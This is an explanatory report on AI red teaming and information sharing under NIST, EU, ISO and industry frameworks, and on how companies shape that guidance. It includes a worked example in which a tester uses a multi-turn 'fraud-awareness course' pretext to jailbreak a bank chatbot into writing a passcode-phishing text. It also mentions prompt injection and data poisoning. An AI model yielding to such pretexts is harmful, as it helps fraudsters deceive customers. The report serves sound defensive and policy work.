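# Industry input and information sharing in AI red teaming under risk-management frameworks

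## What do risk-management frameworks ask for on red teaming and information sharing?

AI red teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses before others do. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy, and computer security specialists adopted it long before AI developers did. A risk-management framework is a structured set of steps for identifying, measuring and reducing an organisation's risks. Governments, standards bodies and companies have written several for AI, with recurring instructions to test systems as an attacker would and share the findings. These instructions tend to be short, so organisations still have to work out how many attacks to try, how to grade a finding and whom to tell. Companies and industry bodies have been supplying answers.

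The best-known framework is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (AI RMF), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for voluntary use in January 2023. NIST added a supplement on generative AI in 2024. Developers of the most capable models publish their own policies, and the European Union has a code of practice for these developers. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, that any organisation can use.

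### Red teaming and its neighbours

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a supplement usually called the Generative AI Profile, describes red teaming as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws and vulnerabilities, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with system developers". A flaw here means any property of an AI system that can lead to harm or unintended behaviour. Flaws include security vulnerabilities, but also problems that no attacker has to exploit, such as a chatbot giving worse advice in Spanish than in English. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help.

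Red teaming differs from benchmark testing, though people often confuse the two. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed set of questions, so the scores are comparable. A red teamer changes tactics after each answer, which makes red teaming better at finding failures nobody had thought to write a question about, but much worse at producing scores that can be compared across systems. If a red team finds nothing, that shows only that those people found nothing in the time they had. NIST is wary of both methods because benchmark results may not carry over to real use, and jailbreak tests "may not systematically assess validity or reliability risks", meaning that a system can resist every attack and still give wrong answers.

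Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into computers and networks. A jailbreak can work on a chatbot even when every server behind it is secure, so penetration testing and red teaming a model do not replace each other. The EU code uses "red-teaming" for both model evaluation and, in its appendix on security, checks of network and physical access, so a company's statement that it "red teams" could mean either. An auditor checks whether an organisation follows its own rules or an outside standard, and would read the red team's reports and ask whether anyone had acted on them.

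### One jailbreak, from discovery to sharing

Suppose a bank runs a customer chatbot on a language model that it rents from a developer. The developer has trained the model to refuse to help with fraud, and the bank has added a filter. Before an update, a tester on the bank's red team tells the chatbot that she is preparing a fraud-awareness course, then asks for more and more realistic sample messages over several turns. The chatbot eventually writes a text in the bank's style that asks the reader for a one-time passcode.

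A model's answers vary, so one success doesn't show how often an attack works. The red teamer runs the conversation forty times from the start and gets the forbidden text fourteen times, an attack success rate of 35%. She keeps the transcripts, the model version and the settings because others need them to reproduce the finding.

Then the team has to decide how serious the trick is. The bank reasonably rates it high because it takes no skill, works about a third of the time, and produces output that is ready to send. The developer might look at the same transcripts and, just as reasonably, rate it low because any competent fraudster can write such a text without help.

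The bank can only partly fix the problem. It tightens its filter and reruns the forty attack conversations, one of which succeeds. It then checks that the filter still lets through customers with honest questions about fraud. Because the weakness is in the model, which the bank cannot retrain, the bank also writes to the developer.

What the bank has to report depends on what it finds in its logs. If no customer ever used the trick, the bank has found only a flaw. If a customer obtained such a text last month but never sent it, that was a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the customer sent it and someone lost their savings, that was an incident, an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary it was meant to stay within. Incident reporting, the formal notice to an authority, normally begins only once an incident has occurred.

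Information sharing can begin much earlier than incident reporting. If a bank finds a weakness in an AI model it rents, other banks renting the same model probably have the same weakness, and a warning would be useful to them even if nobody has lost anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, also distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting in slides for a presentation on NIST's website. The slides describe incident reporting as one-way, from industry to authority, after the event and within a set period. They list jailbreaks under information sharing, as examples of vulnerabilities.

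Definitions of "incident" vary. In the Generative AI Profile, an incident occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system contributes, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A set of slides on NIST's website divides incidents into two categories, attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction. The working definition of the first category covers anything that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Because this includes imminent threats, some events that an organization might otherwise record as near misses count as incidents.

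### The NIST framework and its four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the part of the framework that lists what organisations should achieve. It has four functions, divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence describing a desirable outcome. NIST says that the actions are not a checklist and that users may choose the subcategories that suit their needs and resources.

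Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies across the other three functions. Under this function, the bank decides whether to have a red team, who reads its reports and who may delay an update. The most important subcategory for testing and sharing is Govern 4.3, under which organisations have practices "in place to enable AI testing, identification of incidents, and information sharing". It does not specify which tests to run, which information to share, or with whom to share it.

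Map establishes the system's context: what it is for, who uses it, what it depends on and what could go wrong. A bank that did this well would list fraud as a risk before testing began and would know which parts of its chatbot belong to the developer. NIST suggests using past uses of similar systems and public incident reports to judge how likely and how large each impact is. Banks can also use incidents published by other banks as test cases.

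The Measure function covers testing. NIST asks for regular evaluation for safety risks (Measure 2.6) and a documented evaluation of security and resilience (Measure 2.7). Under Measure 1.3, regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, so the engineer who wrote the bank's filter should not be the only person attacking it. None of the 72 subcategories mentions red teaming by name, but it is one way to meet several of them.

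Under Manage, the organisation ranks its measured risks by impact, likelihood and available resources, and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each one. It also communicates incidents and errors to "relevant AI actors, including affected communities" (Manage 4.3). For the bank, those actors plausibly include the developer and any customers who lost money. NIST leaves open whether they include a rival bank.

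### What the Generative AI Profile adds

The Profile is more concrete. It attaches suggested actions to many of the subcategories, and red teaming appears throughout. NIST suggests using it to find unforeseen failures, check whether a model leaks personal or confidential information, and test resistance to attacks such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that the model reads), data poisoning (tampering with what the model learns from) and model extraction (copying a model by querying it). NIST also suggests that organisations run adversarial tests regularly, use testers who are not developing the same model, record the instructions they give the testers, and consider the results when deciding whether to deploy.

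NIST also describes four kinds of team. Members of the public bring varied experience and work best in large numbers. Experts bring knowledge of a relevant field, such as medicine, biotechnology or cybersecurity. Where experts are scarce, a mixed team can have them check or improve prompts that the public wrote. In the fourth kind, AI systems do part of the attacking alongside people, which can cost less and may suit different types of harm. A mixed team looks like the natural choice for the bank, with fraud investigators revising prompts written by ordinary customers. NIST cautions that red-team results need further analysis before an organisation builds them into policy, but gives no method for that analysis. The Profile has no minimum number of attempts and no severity scale, so the bank would have to choose both its forty runs and its "high" rating itself.

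On incidents, NIST suggests that organisations settle the minimum contents of a report, and offers nine fields:

- system ID
- title
- reporter
- system or source
- data reported
- date
- description
- impacts
- stakeholders affected

Organizations should also track errors, near misses and negative impacts, review each incident afterward, and report to authorities where the law requires it. NIST names public resources for communicating incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and CVE, the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In 2024, NIST acknowledged that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents.

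The advice is least detailed on sharing between organisations. Of the three actions that NIST attaches to Govern 4.3, one concerns watermarks and similar techniques, and another is the nine-field report. The third is to verify that individuals and organisations have mechanisms for sharing information about "any negative impact" from generative AI. A jailbreak that the bank catches in testing has had no negative impact yet, so the bank could follow all three actions without ever warning anyone outside the bank.

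According to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a new version is in progress, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST says it will revise the Playbook, a companion volume of suggested tactics, only after the framework. Neither a revised framework nor a second edition of the Profile appears to have come out by early December 2026, so the 2023 and 2024 texts are still the ones to use, even though President Trump revoked the executive order behind the Profile in January 2025. If the revision keeps to the Action Plan's list, Govern 4.3 should stay unchanged, since it mentions none of those subjects. The Profile's advice to recruit demographically diverse red teams seems more likely to change.

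NIST's newer documents are narrower in scope. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, focusing on agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. The draft uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where earlier NIST publications use "AI", and is open for comment until 18 December. A shared taxonomy would at least let the bank and the developer use the same name for the same attack.

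### Developers' own frameworks and the EU code

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on the severe risks of its most capable models and the safeguards those risks require. It usually defines tiers of dangerous capability, such as giving a novice substantial help towards a biological weapon, and commits the developer to having certain safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches a given tier. Red teamers first try to draw out everything the model can do, to see which tier it has reached. They ideally test a version with its refusals removed, because refusals can lead the developer to underestimate the model's capabilities. They then attack the version with safeguards to see whether the safeguards hold.

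METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an example framework that others can copy (METR, 2025). It has sections on risk tiers, mitigations, evaluation standards, monitoring after release, outside evaluators and readiness for serious incidents. An earlier version covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Real frameworks have no common template, and a developer acting alone sets its own thresholds.

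The EU code narrows that freedom for developers who sign it. Its safety and security chapter, one of three, applies only to companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The Act is binding, and Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing. A company that doesn't sign the code must still meet this requirement some other way.

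The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to having a framework with measurable tiers, at least one of which the model has not yet reached, and to giving the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. It does not explicitly require red teaming, which it lists only as an example evaluation method alongside benchmarks and simulations. But signatories also commit to open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour and to checking that their safeguards work under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaking, which would be hard to do without something very like red teaming.

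The chapter is also far more specific than NIST about the conditions for evaluations. Evaluators get access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and the suggested time for most evaluations is at least 20 business days. Independent external evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer's report to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show only favorable ones.

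According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, with the first report due in 2 to 15 days depending on severity. Near misses have no such deadline, but a developer may still have to reassess its framework or update its model report after one, and the AI Office receives the update. The provisions on sharing between companies are weaker. In the recitals, the introductory statements of principle, signatories "recognise the advantages" of sharing evaluation methods and accept that cooperation may involve agreements to exchange information, but no commitment requires one developer to tell another about a jailbreak.

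This chapter addresses model providers, so the bank has no duties under it. The bank's finding could reach the AI Office through the developer, which has to make it easy for customers to report serious incidents, but one jailbreak that produces fraud texts would probably fall well short of a systemic risk.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The bank could seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a management-system standard in the same family as ISO 9001 for quality. It requires an organisation to adopt a policy for its AI work, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists controls, and the organisation has to justify any that it leaves out. An outside auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the standard. RockCyber, a security consultancy, treats certification as an optional addition once a company has worked through the NIST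 functions. A certificate is evidence that the bank has a process for dealing with jailbreaks, but customers can't learn from it how often jailbreaks succeed against the chatbot.

| Document | Required | Recommended | Left to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Nothing; use is voluntary | Regular safety and security testing, with assessors who did not build the system; practices for sharing information | Which subcategories to adopt, how to test, how much risk to accept |
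| Generative AI Profile | Nothing; use is voluntary | Red teaming against named attacks; records of near misses; a nine-field incident report | Number of attempts, severity scale, whom to tell and when |
| Frontier AI framework | What the developer has promised, and what any law or code it falls under adds | No common set; METR's example is one model to follow | Mostly the thresholds and the tests behind them |
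| EU code, safety and security chapter | For signatories: a framework, open-ended testing, safeguards that withstand jailbreaking, outside evaluators with exceptions, incident reports | Red teaming as an example method; cooperation between developers | Choice of methods, where to set the tiers |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | For a certificate: a working management system with risk assessment and internal audit | Guidance on putting the controls into practice | Test methods, acceptable level of risk |

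## How does industry input get into the guidance?

NIST cannot make the bank or its developer follow the AI RMF, so it has to write guidance that companies will want to use. It also needs their knowledge, since companies run most of the systems in question and employ many of the people who know how to attack them. A document can go through as many as six stages, and industry can contribute to most of them:

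1. NIST publishes a request for information, a list of questions that anyone may answer.
2. NIST staff write a draft and release it.
3. Companies, researchers and members of the public send written comments, usually within about two months.
4. A working group, such as a task group in NIST's AI consortium, contributes research or text. This can happen at any point.
5. NIST publishes a revised draft or a final version.
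6. On a few topics, NIST submits its text to a private standards body, which may turn it into a formal standard.

Few documents go through all six. NIST's guidance on red teaming the most capable models seems to have stalled at a revised draft.

### From a request to a draft

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for guidelines on AI red-teaming tests, and NIST asked the public what they should contain. The think tank IAPS replied with its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*. It pointed out that practitioners used "red-teaming" for many different techniques and asked NIST to define the types. It also asked for advice on threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, how and why) and on "adversary simulation", in which testers imitate well-resourced, persistent attackers.

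Carnegie Mellon University hosted a workshop in February 2024 to help NIST with the same task. Elham Tabassi of NIST explained what the order required, and the panels included staff from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the white paper on the event, records how little companies agreed on at the time. Hoda Heidari, a Carnegie Mellon professor, presented her group's analysis of six red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. Some teams consisted of subject experts, some of randomly chosen members of the community, and some of language models. Some companies ran one round and others ran several. Their targets were often as vague as "harmful" behaviour, which Heidari thought could lead testers to look for whatever was easiest to find. Many gave no details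 of how they had addressed the problems.

Heidari proposed that guidelines should require organisers to specify the model version, the threat, the team's make-up and the criteria for success before an exercise. During it they would record the testers' time, access and instructions, and afterwards they would decide who could read the report and who could verify it. The industry panel leaned towards testing whole systems as well as models, and one panellist wanted legislation to standardise the practice. The white paper doesn't attribute most of the panels' remarks, so it is hard to tell which company wanted what.

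The U.S. AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now known as CAISI, published the first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that could also give serious help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack. In Practice 4.2, the institute advised developers to use red teams to test whether attackers could get past a model's safeguards. It also advised them to list likely attackers and compare the red team's skills, time and resources with those of the attackers. This is close to what IAPS had asked for, though other respondents may well have asked for it too.

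### What happened to ITI's request

ITI, a trade association for global technology companies, commented on this draft. According to ExecutiveGov's *ITI Offers Recommendations to Improve NIST Guidance on Dual-Use Foundation Model Risks*, it mainly asked for more technical guidance on red teaming, a clearer division of responsibilities between the developer and the end user, and a list of what organisations should disclose and to whom.

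The institute published its second draft in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society, and lists five key updates. Red teaming isn't one of them, but Practice 4.2 did change, although it has nine recommendations in both versions.

| | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
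|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Before judging misuse unlikely, verify that a well-resourced red team cannot achieve it | Evaluate whether a well-resourced red team can achieve it |
| Testers | External experts, meaningfully independent of the developer | People able to do the task; independence is one factor to consider |
| Substitute tasks | Choose them by the same rules as for capability tests | Make sure they are at least as easy as the real harm |
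| Measuring success | Specify the goal in advance | Specify the task and a performance metric |
| What to test | Each level of access that an attacker might have | The same, and consider testing without safeguards, with them, and inside a product |
| How long results hold | State the period | No stated period; consider what may become public |
| Records | Include a summary of the red team's strategies | A high-level summary of results, with the red team's feedback |

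The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) includes some of the technical guidance ITI wanted. The rule on substitute tasks is an improvement, because testers often cannot safely attempt the real task, and if the substitute is harder, a failed attack gives false reassurance. The performance metric also helps. But Practice 4.2 does not specify a number of attempts or a set of attack techniques. Much of the new technical material is in an appendix on measuring what a model can do, which describes six kinds of test environment and three ways of grading results that a red team could borrow.

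ITI had more success with its request about responsibilities. The second draft adds a section on eight groups, from cloud providers and app stores to academics and the public. The institute also suggested some recipients for disclosures, such as other developers and AI incident databases, and advised organisations to share their threat profiles to build common knowledge. It still let each organisation decide what to share and with whom.

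None of this proves that ITI caused the changes. SIIA (2024), a software trade association, also asked for guidance covering the whole supply chain. Two of the changes, the weaker preference for outside testers and the lighter burden of proof, reduced the demands on developers, but ExecutiveGov doesn't report that ITI asked for either.

Other commenters had mixed results too:

- SIIA wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The institute didn't adopt the label, but it added a footnote conceding that current science may put some objectives out of reach.
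- The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted it made clear that companies need not publish their documents on misuse risk. In the second draft, the institute explained that documentation could be for internal records, and that sensitive details might go only to national security authorities. It kept its recommendation to publish transparency reports.
- ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from a think tank, called for a way to report incidents. In the first draft, the practice on reporting misuse covered employees and contractors. The second extended it to the public.
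- CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, wanted red teamers to look beyond the model to the products around it, and the new advice on testing inside a product goes some way towards that.
- IAPS, which also commented on this draft, proposed rearranging the seven objectives to follow a model's life cycle. The institute kept its own arrangement and included a diagram showing where each objective falls in the cycle.

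The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group outside industry, also welcomes changes in line with its earlier feedback. Organisations have a reason to claim success, so these statements are weak evidence of influence, but they come from both inside and outside industry.

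President Trump revoked the executive order five days after the second draft came out. The comment period closed in March 2025, and no later version appears to exist.

### The consortium

NIST set up a consortium to get labour, data and models from outside organisations as well as opinions. NIST (2023) called for members in November 2023, and asked them to contribute some combination of:

- expertise, for example in measurement, system design or how people work with AI
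- models, data or products
- infrastructure for joint projects
- space for visiting researchers, workshops and conferences

More than 600 organisations sent letters of interest in the AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which launched in February 2024 with over 200 members and later grew to more than 280. At the launch, NIST named guidelines for red teaming among the consortium's tasks. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)* lists nine areas of work, one of which combines these guidelines with privacy-preserving machine learning. The members first met in person in December 2024.

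Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a US federal laboratory does research with an outside partner and can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but cannot pay the partner. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* list some of the current terms. A member has to name everyone who will work on consortium projects, even informally. Foreign organisations can join but individuals cannot. Members may describe their role in public only in a paragraph that NIST has written, and should send NIST the text of any outside article about it for clearance. If the bank joined, its red teamer would be expected to get this clearance before blogging about what she learned there.

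That leaves NIST as the main source of public information on what the consortium does, and it has published very little. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency has not shared records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The consortium does not seem to have published a red-teaming guide under its own name. The closest are the red-teaming advice in the Generative AI Profile and Practice 4.2, and outsiders can't tell how much of either came from members. In their comments on the misuse draft, Abbate and Lekas of SIIA urged the institute to have the consortium "develop, red-team, and fine tune" the text before finalising it, presumably because they thought the consortium had not yet done enough.

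On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and shifted its focus to measurement, innovation and the adoption of AI, including the promotion of US technology. The formal notice, NIST (2026), cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. NIST accepts new members first come, first served, and expected work to resume in earnest in August. It has six task groups:

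- AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft, on how to check that a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose
- Annotation for AI Risks & Validity, which is building a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts
- AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods, on gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation
- Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), a project with the intelligence research agency IARPA on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack
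- AI Documentation Cards, which is writing templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests
- Chemical and Biological Security, which NIST is restarting from the old consortium

None is named for red teaming. BENGAL probably comes closest, but its purpose is to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis. The evaluation group could take up red teaming if its members wanted to.

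NIST's recent drafts outside the consortium don't fill the gap either. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, introduces a draft on automated benchmarks and says only that CAISI anticipates guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments; comments on it closed in October. Such an assessment could include red teaming, but the method is general.

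### Zero drafts and private standards bodies

The "Zero Draft" in the first task group's name refers to a pilot project that NIST announced in March 2025. Private bodies write formal standards through committees that work by consensus, which can take years. A zero draft is meant to give the committee a head start. NIST asks for suggestions, picks a topic, releases an outline, expands it into a full draft, revises the draft after more comments, and submits it to a standards body as a proposal. Suggestions come in by email, at listening sessions hosted by other organisations, through a coordination group on AI standards, and through the consortium, according to *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, who leads NIST's work in this area.

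Once NIST submits a draft to a standards committee, the committee can rewrite it or decline to take it up. NIST says in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) that it will have no more influence over the final standard than a typical contributor to a national body of ISO/IEC. A company that cares about the outcome therefore has to take part both in NIST's drafting and in the committee.

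There are two zero drafts so far. The one on documenting datasets and models reached a full public draft in July 2026. The one on testing is still an outline, and NIST says it will provide a general framework without focusing on specific methods. Even if this draft becomes an international standard, it probably won't cover how the bank should run a red team.

SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, wrote ISO/IEC 42001. In 2025 it was still drafting ISO/IEC 42119-7, the red teaming part of a series on testing AI. There seems to be no finished international standard on AI red teaming yet.

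Industry and volunteer groups can publish faster because they don't need national delegations to agree. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, has a guide to red teaming generative AI. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, writes security guidance and shares tools. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, builds benchmarks, including one for resistance to jailbreaks. Their work also reaches NIST. MLCommons belongs to the NIST consortium, and companies cited OWASP's lists in answering NIST's latest request for information.

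### Do large firms write the rules for themselves?

One concern is that the companies with the most to gain from lenient guidance also help write it. They can afford to send staff to meetings, and guidance that matches what they already do costs them little and may burden smaller rivals. The usual reply is that these companies know how the systems work and fail, and that guidance written without them would be impractical.

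The consortium's membership gives the worry some support. The list that NIST updated in October 2026 has about 190 names, down from 280. Roughly half are companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and about ten more are trade associations. But more than 40 are universities or parts of universities, and the rest include civil rights groups, privacy advocates and nonprofits that study AI risk. The list doesn't show who does the work, though, and the entry requirement of expertise, data, products or models is easier for Google to meet than for the New York Public Library, which is also a member.

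Some organisations use more than one route. ITI and SIIA both belong to the consortium and commented on the misuse draft. The Federation of American Scientists, an advocacy group from outside industry, is also a member, and two of its staff, Titus and Langevin, wrote *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024).

The best public evidence of what companies ask for comes from a more recent consultation. In March 2026, NIST received more than 80 substantive comments on the security of AI agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews them for the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. Most of the filers it lists are companies or trade associations, along with several universities and think tanks and a California privacy regulator. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than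 create a new one. Trade associations wanted the guidance to stay voluntary and non-prescriptive.

Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think industry capture is a major problem for now. They argue that the filers sell different things, such as models, cloud services, identity software and monitoring tools, so no single firm's preferences would define the framework. That seems right, but it only addresses the risk that one company will win at the others' expense. If nearly all of them would like fewer obligations, their variety doesn't stop the guidance from reflecting that preference.

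They are more worried about the choice of a technical design. Many filers want each agent to have its own verifiable digital identity, and several are promoting their own way of doing it. If NIST picked one, every other firm would have to build to it. ACT, which represents app developers, was the only filer to raise the effect on competition directly. It warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could lock out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam add that voluntary guidance can become hard to refuse, because courts may treat it as the benchmark for reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may adopt it. The bank could then have to follow the guidance in practice, even though it was not legally required to.

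The same comments also contain knowledge that NIST would struggle to get elsewhere. Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an agent that causes harm while using access it legitimately has. Companies that run agents are likely to notice this gap early. Cognition, which makes a coding agent, argued for isolating agents in virtual machines rather than containers, which are lighter but share the core of the host's operating system. Other engineers can check that reason, whatever Cognition's commercial interests. Filers also proposed more sharing, including a public catalogue of AI vulnerabilities and wider use of ISACs, the bodies through which firms in a sector exchange security information.

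The same comment often reflects both self-interest and expertise, and readers can only separate them if they can see the comment. NIST makes only some of this input public. The comments on agents and the suggestions for the zero drafts are public, but the consortium's discussions aren't, and CAISI doesn't plan to publish the feedback on its benchmark guidelines, though it may have to disclose it. Critics worry about changes like the one to Practice 4.2, which made outside testers optional. NIST neither listed nor explained that change in the key updates. But the institute kept its advice to publish transparency reports, pay people who find flaws and promise not to sue good-faith researchers, which a purely self-serving industry would presumably have wanted to weaken.

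## What does a shared red-teaming method contain?

The six exercises that Heidari described at the Carnegie Mellon workshop had little in common beyond the name "red teaming". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, drew them from public reports and news stories. Five tested one system each: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The sixth was a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON, where visitors attacked various models.

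Crowdworkers and conference visitors had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while testing of two of the models lasted six or seven months before release. Heidari's concern about easy targets applied mainly to the short sessions. Only half the organisers published examples of what they found, although one of them released all 38,961 of its attacks. Every exercise turned up harmful or risky behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. Outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

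Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming verges on "security theater" when people offer it, loosely defined, as the answer to every worry about AI. Security theater makes people feel safe without making them much safer. They still see some value in red teaming, because in each of the six cases it exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their evidence is limited to what companies disclosed about models from 2023 or earlier, and a company may do far more in private. But customers and regulators also have to rely on disclosures, so the criticism holds for them.

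The study ends with a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. Later guides address many of the same questions in the form of a procedure. The most detailed is probably the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) from the Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body. It has 15 steps, and the institute revised it after red-teaming a system that looks up documents before it answers.

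OWASP's newest guide, the GenAI Red Teaming Manual, version 1.0, has eight phases, according to OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page. It follows a more general guide that OWASP (2025) released the year before. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described it in July as a draft open for public comment. The Frontier Model Forum's brief "What is Red Teaming?" dates from October 2023, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, so the Forum's newer reports on particular kinds of test are a better guide to what its members do now.

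The guides list the steps in much the same order. Testers first decide which harms concern them, what they will attack and how much access they need. They then carry out the attacks and grade and record the results. Someone then fixes the system, and the testers attack it again.

### Threat model, scope and access

The procedure starts with a threat model. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), developers choose broad areas of risk, such as biological weapons, and then work with experts in those areas to describe in detail how serious harm could occur. Developers base their tests on these descriptions. The Forum's members largely agree on some areas of risk. According to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member's framework treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

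The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide starts from the organisation's own system. It is for companies that build or provide products on language models, so it suits the bank better. The red team maps the system, marks the information that needs protecting, and brainstorms with developers, security staff, risk managers and people who know the business. Together they write risk scenarios covering seven topics, including toxic output, privacy, fairness and security, and then pick those in which an attack is likely to work or would do the most damage. For the bank, one scenario is a fraudster using the chatbot to write convincing texts, and another is a stranger getting it to reveal a customer's balance.

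Both bodies want subject experts involved this early. Neither specifies how much risk is acceptable, so the bank has to decide how many fraudulent texts it will accept.

The method also needs a scope, and the main choice is between testing the model and testing the whole product. The Japanese institute wants testers to cover the whole product, because a well-tested model from another company does not make the system around it secure. Feffer and colleagues report that OpenAI's comments to NIST recommended evaluating both. South Korea's science ministry and internet security agency published a guide in July 2026 that divides the targets into four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum's report has a narrower scope, covering what a model can do but not how well new safeguards work,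 so a developer that followed it alone would not learn how easily a criminal could get help from its model.

For a whole product, the Japan AI Safety Institute splits each attack into three questions:

- Can a harmful request get past whatever screens the input?
- Can it make the model produce the harmful output?
- Does that output get past the final checks, and what damage does it do?

This is useful because different answers require different repairs. If the bank's filter catches every fraudulent text after the model writes it, no customer is at risk today, but the bank depends entirely on one filter.

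Testers' access ranges from black-box, where they know nothing about the system's internals, to white-box, where they know its design and settings, with grey-box in between. Black-box testing is closest to an outsider's attack, but white-box testing usually finds more in the same time because testers can aim at particular defences. The bank can examine its own filter from the inside but will normally have only black-box access to the rented model, and the developer's terms may limit how many queries it can send. Under the guides, the organisation chooses the mix.

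The Japanese guide also covers where the test should run. An attack on the live chatbot could slow it down for customers or set off alarms, but results from a test copy may not apply to the live one. Before testing starts, the team should agree on what would make it stop and whom to call about a finding too urgent to wait for the report.

### Choosing the testers

The guides agree with NIST that the people who built a system should not judge it. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the duties of assessment and development teams. The Japan AI Safety Institute says the person who plans the attacks should be independent of the manager responsible for the system, and suggests hiring outsiders where the organisation lacks the skills. It also advises that the contract cover confidential information, forbid subcontracting and specify who is liable if the exercise breaks something.

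Whether to use an internal or external team is still a choice, and Feffer and colleagues explain why it is hard. An internal team may never recommend blocking a release, because its employer wants to release. An external team is more likely to recommend blocking one but often has no power to enforce the recommendation. Feffer and colleagues suggest a mixed team, along with some way of holding the company to account for what it does with the recommendations.

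Language and culture are another reason to bring in outside testers. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, ran a challenge in which more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested models for bias in regional languages. They drew out more than 1,000 stereotypes, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Some of these would be hard to recognise without knowing the community concerned, though the count doesn't show how many an English-speaking team would have missed.

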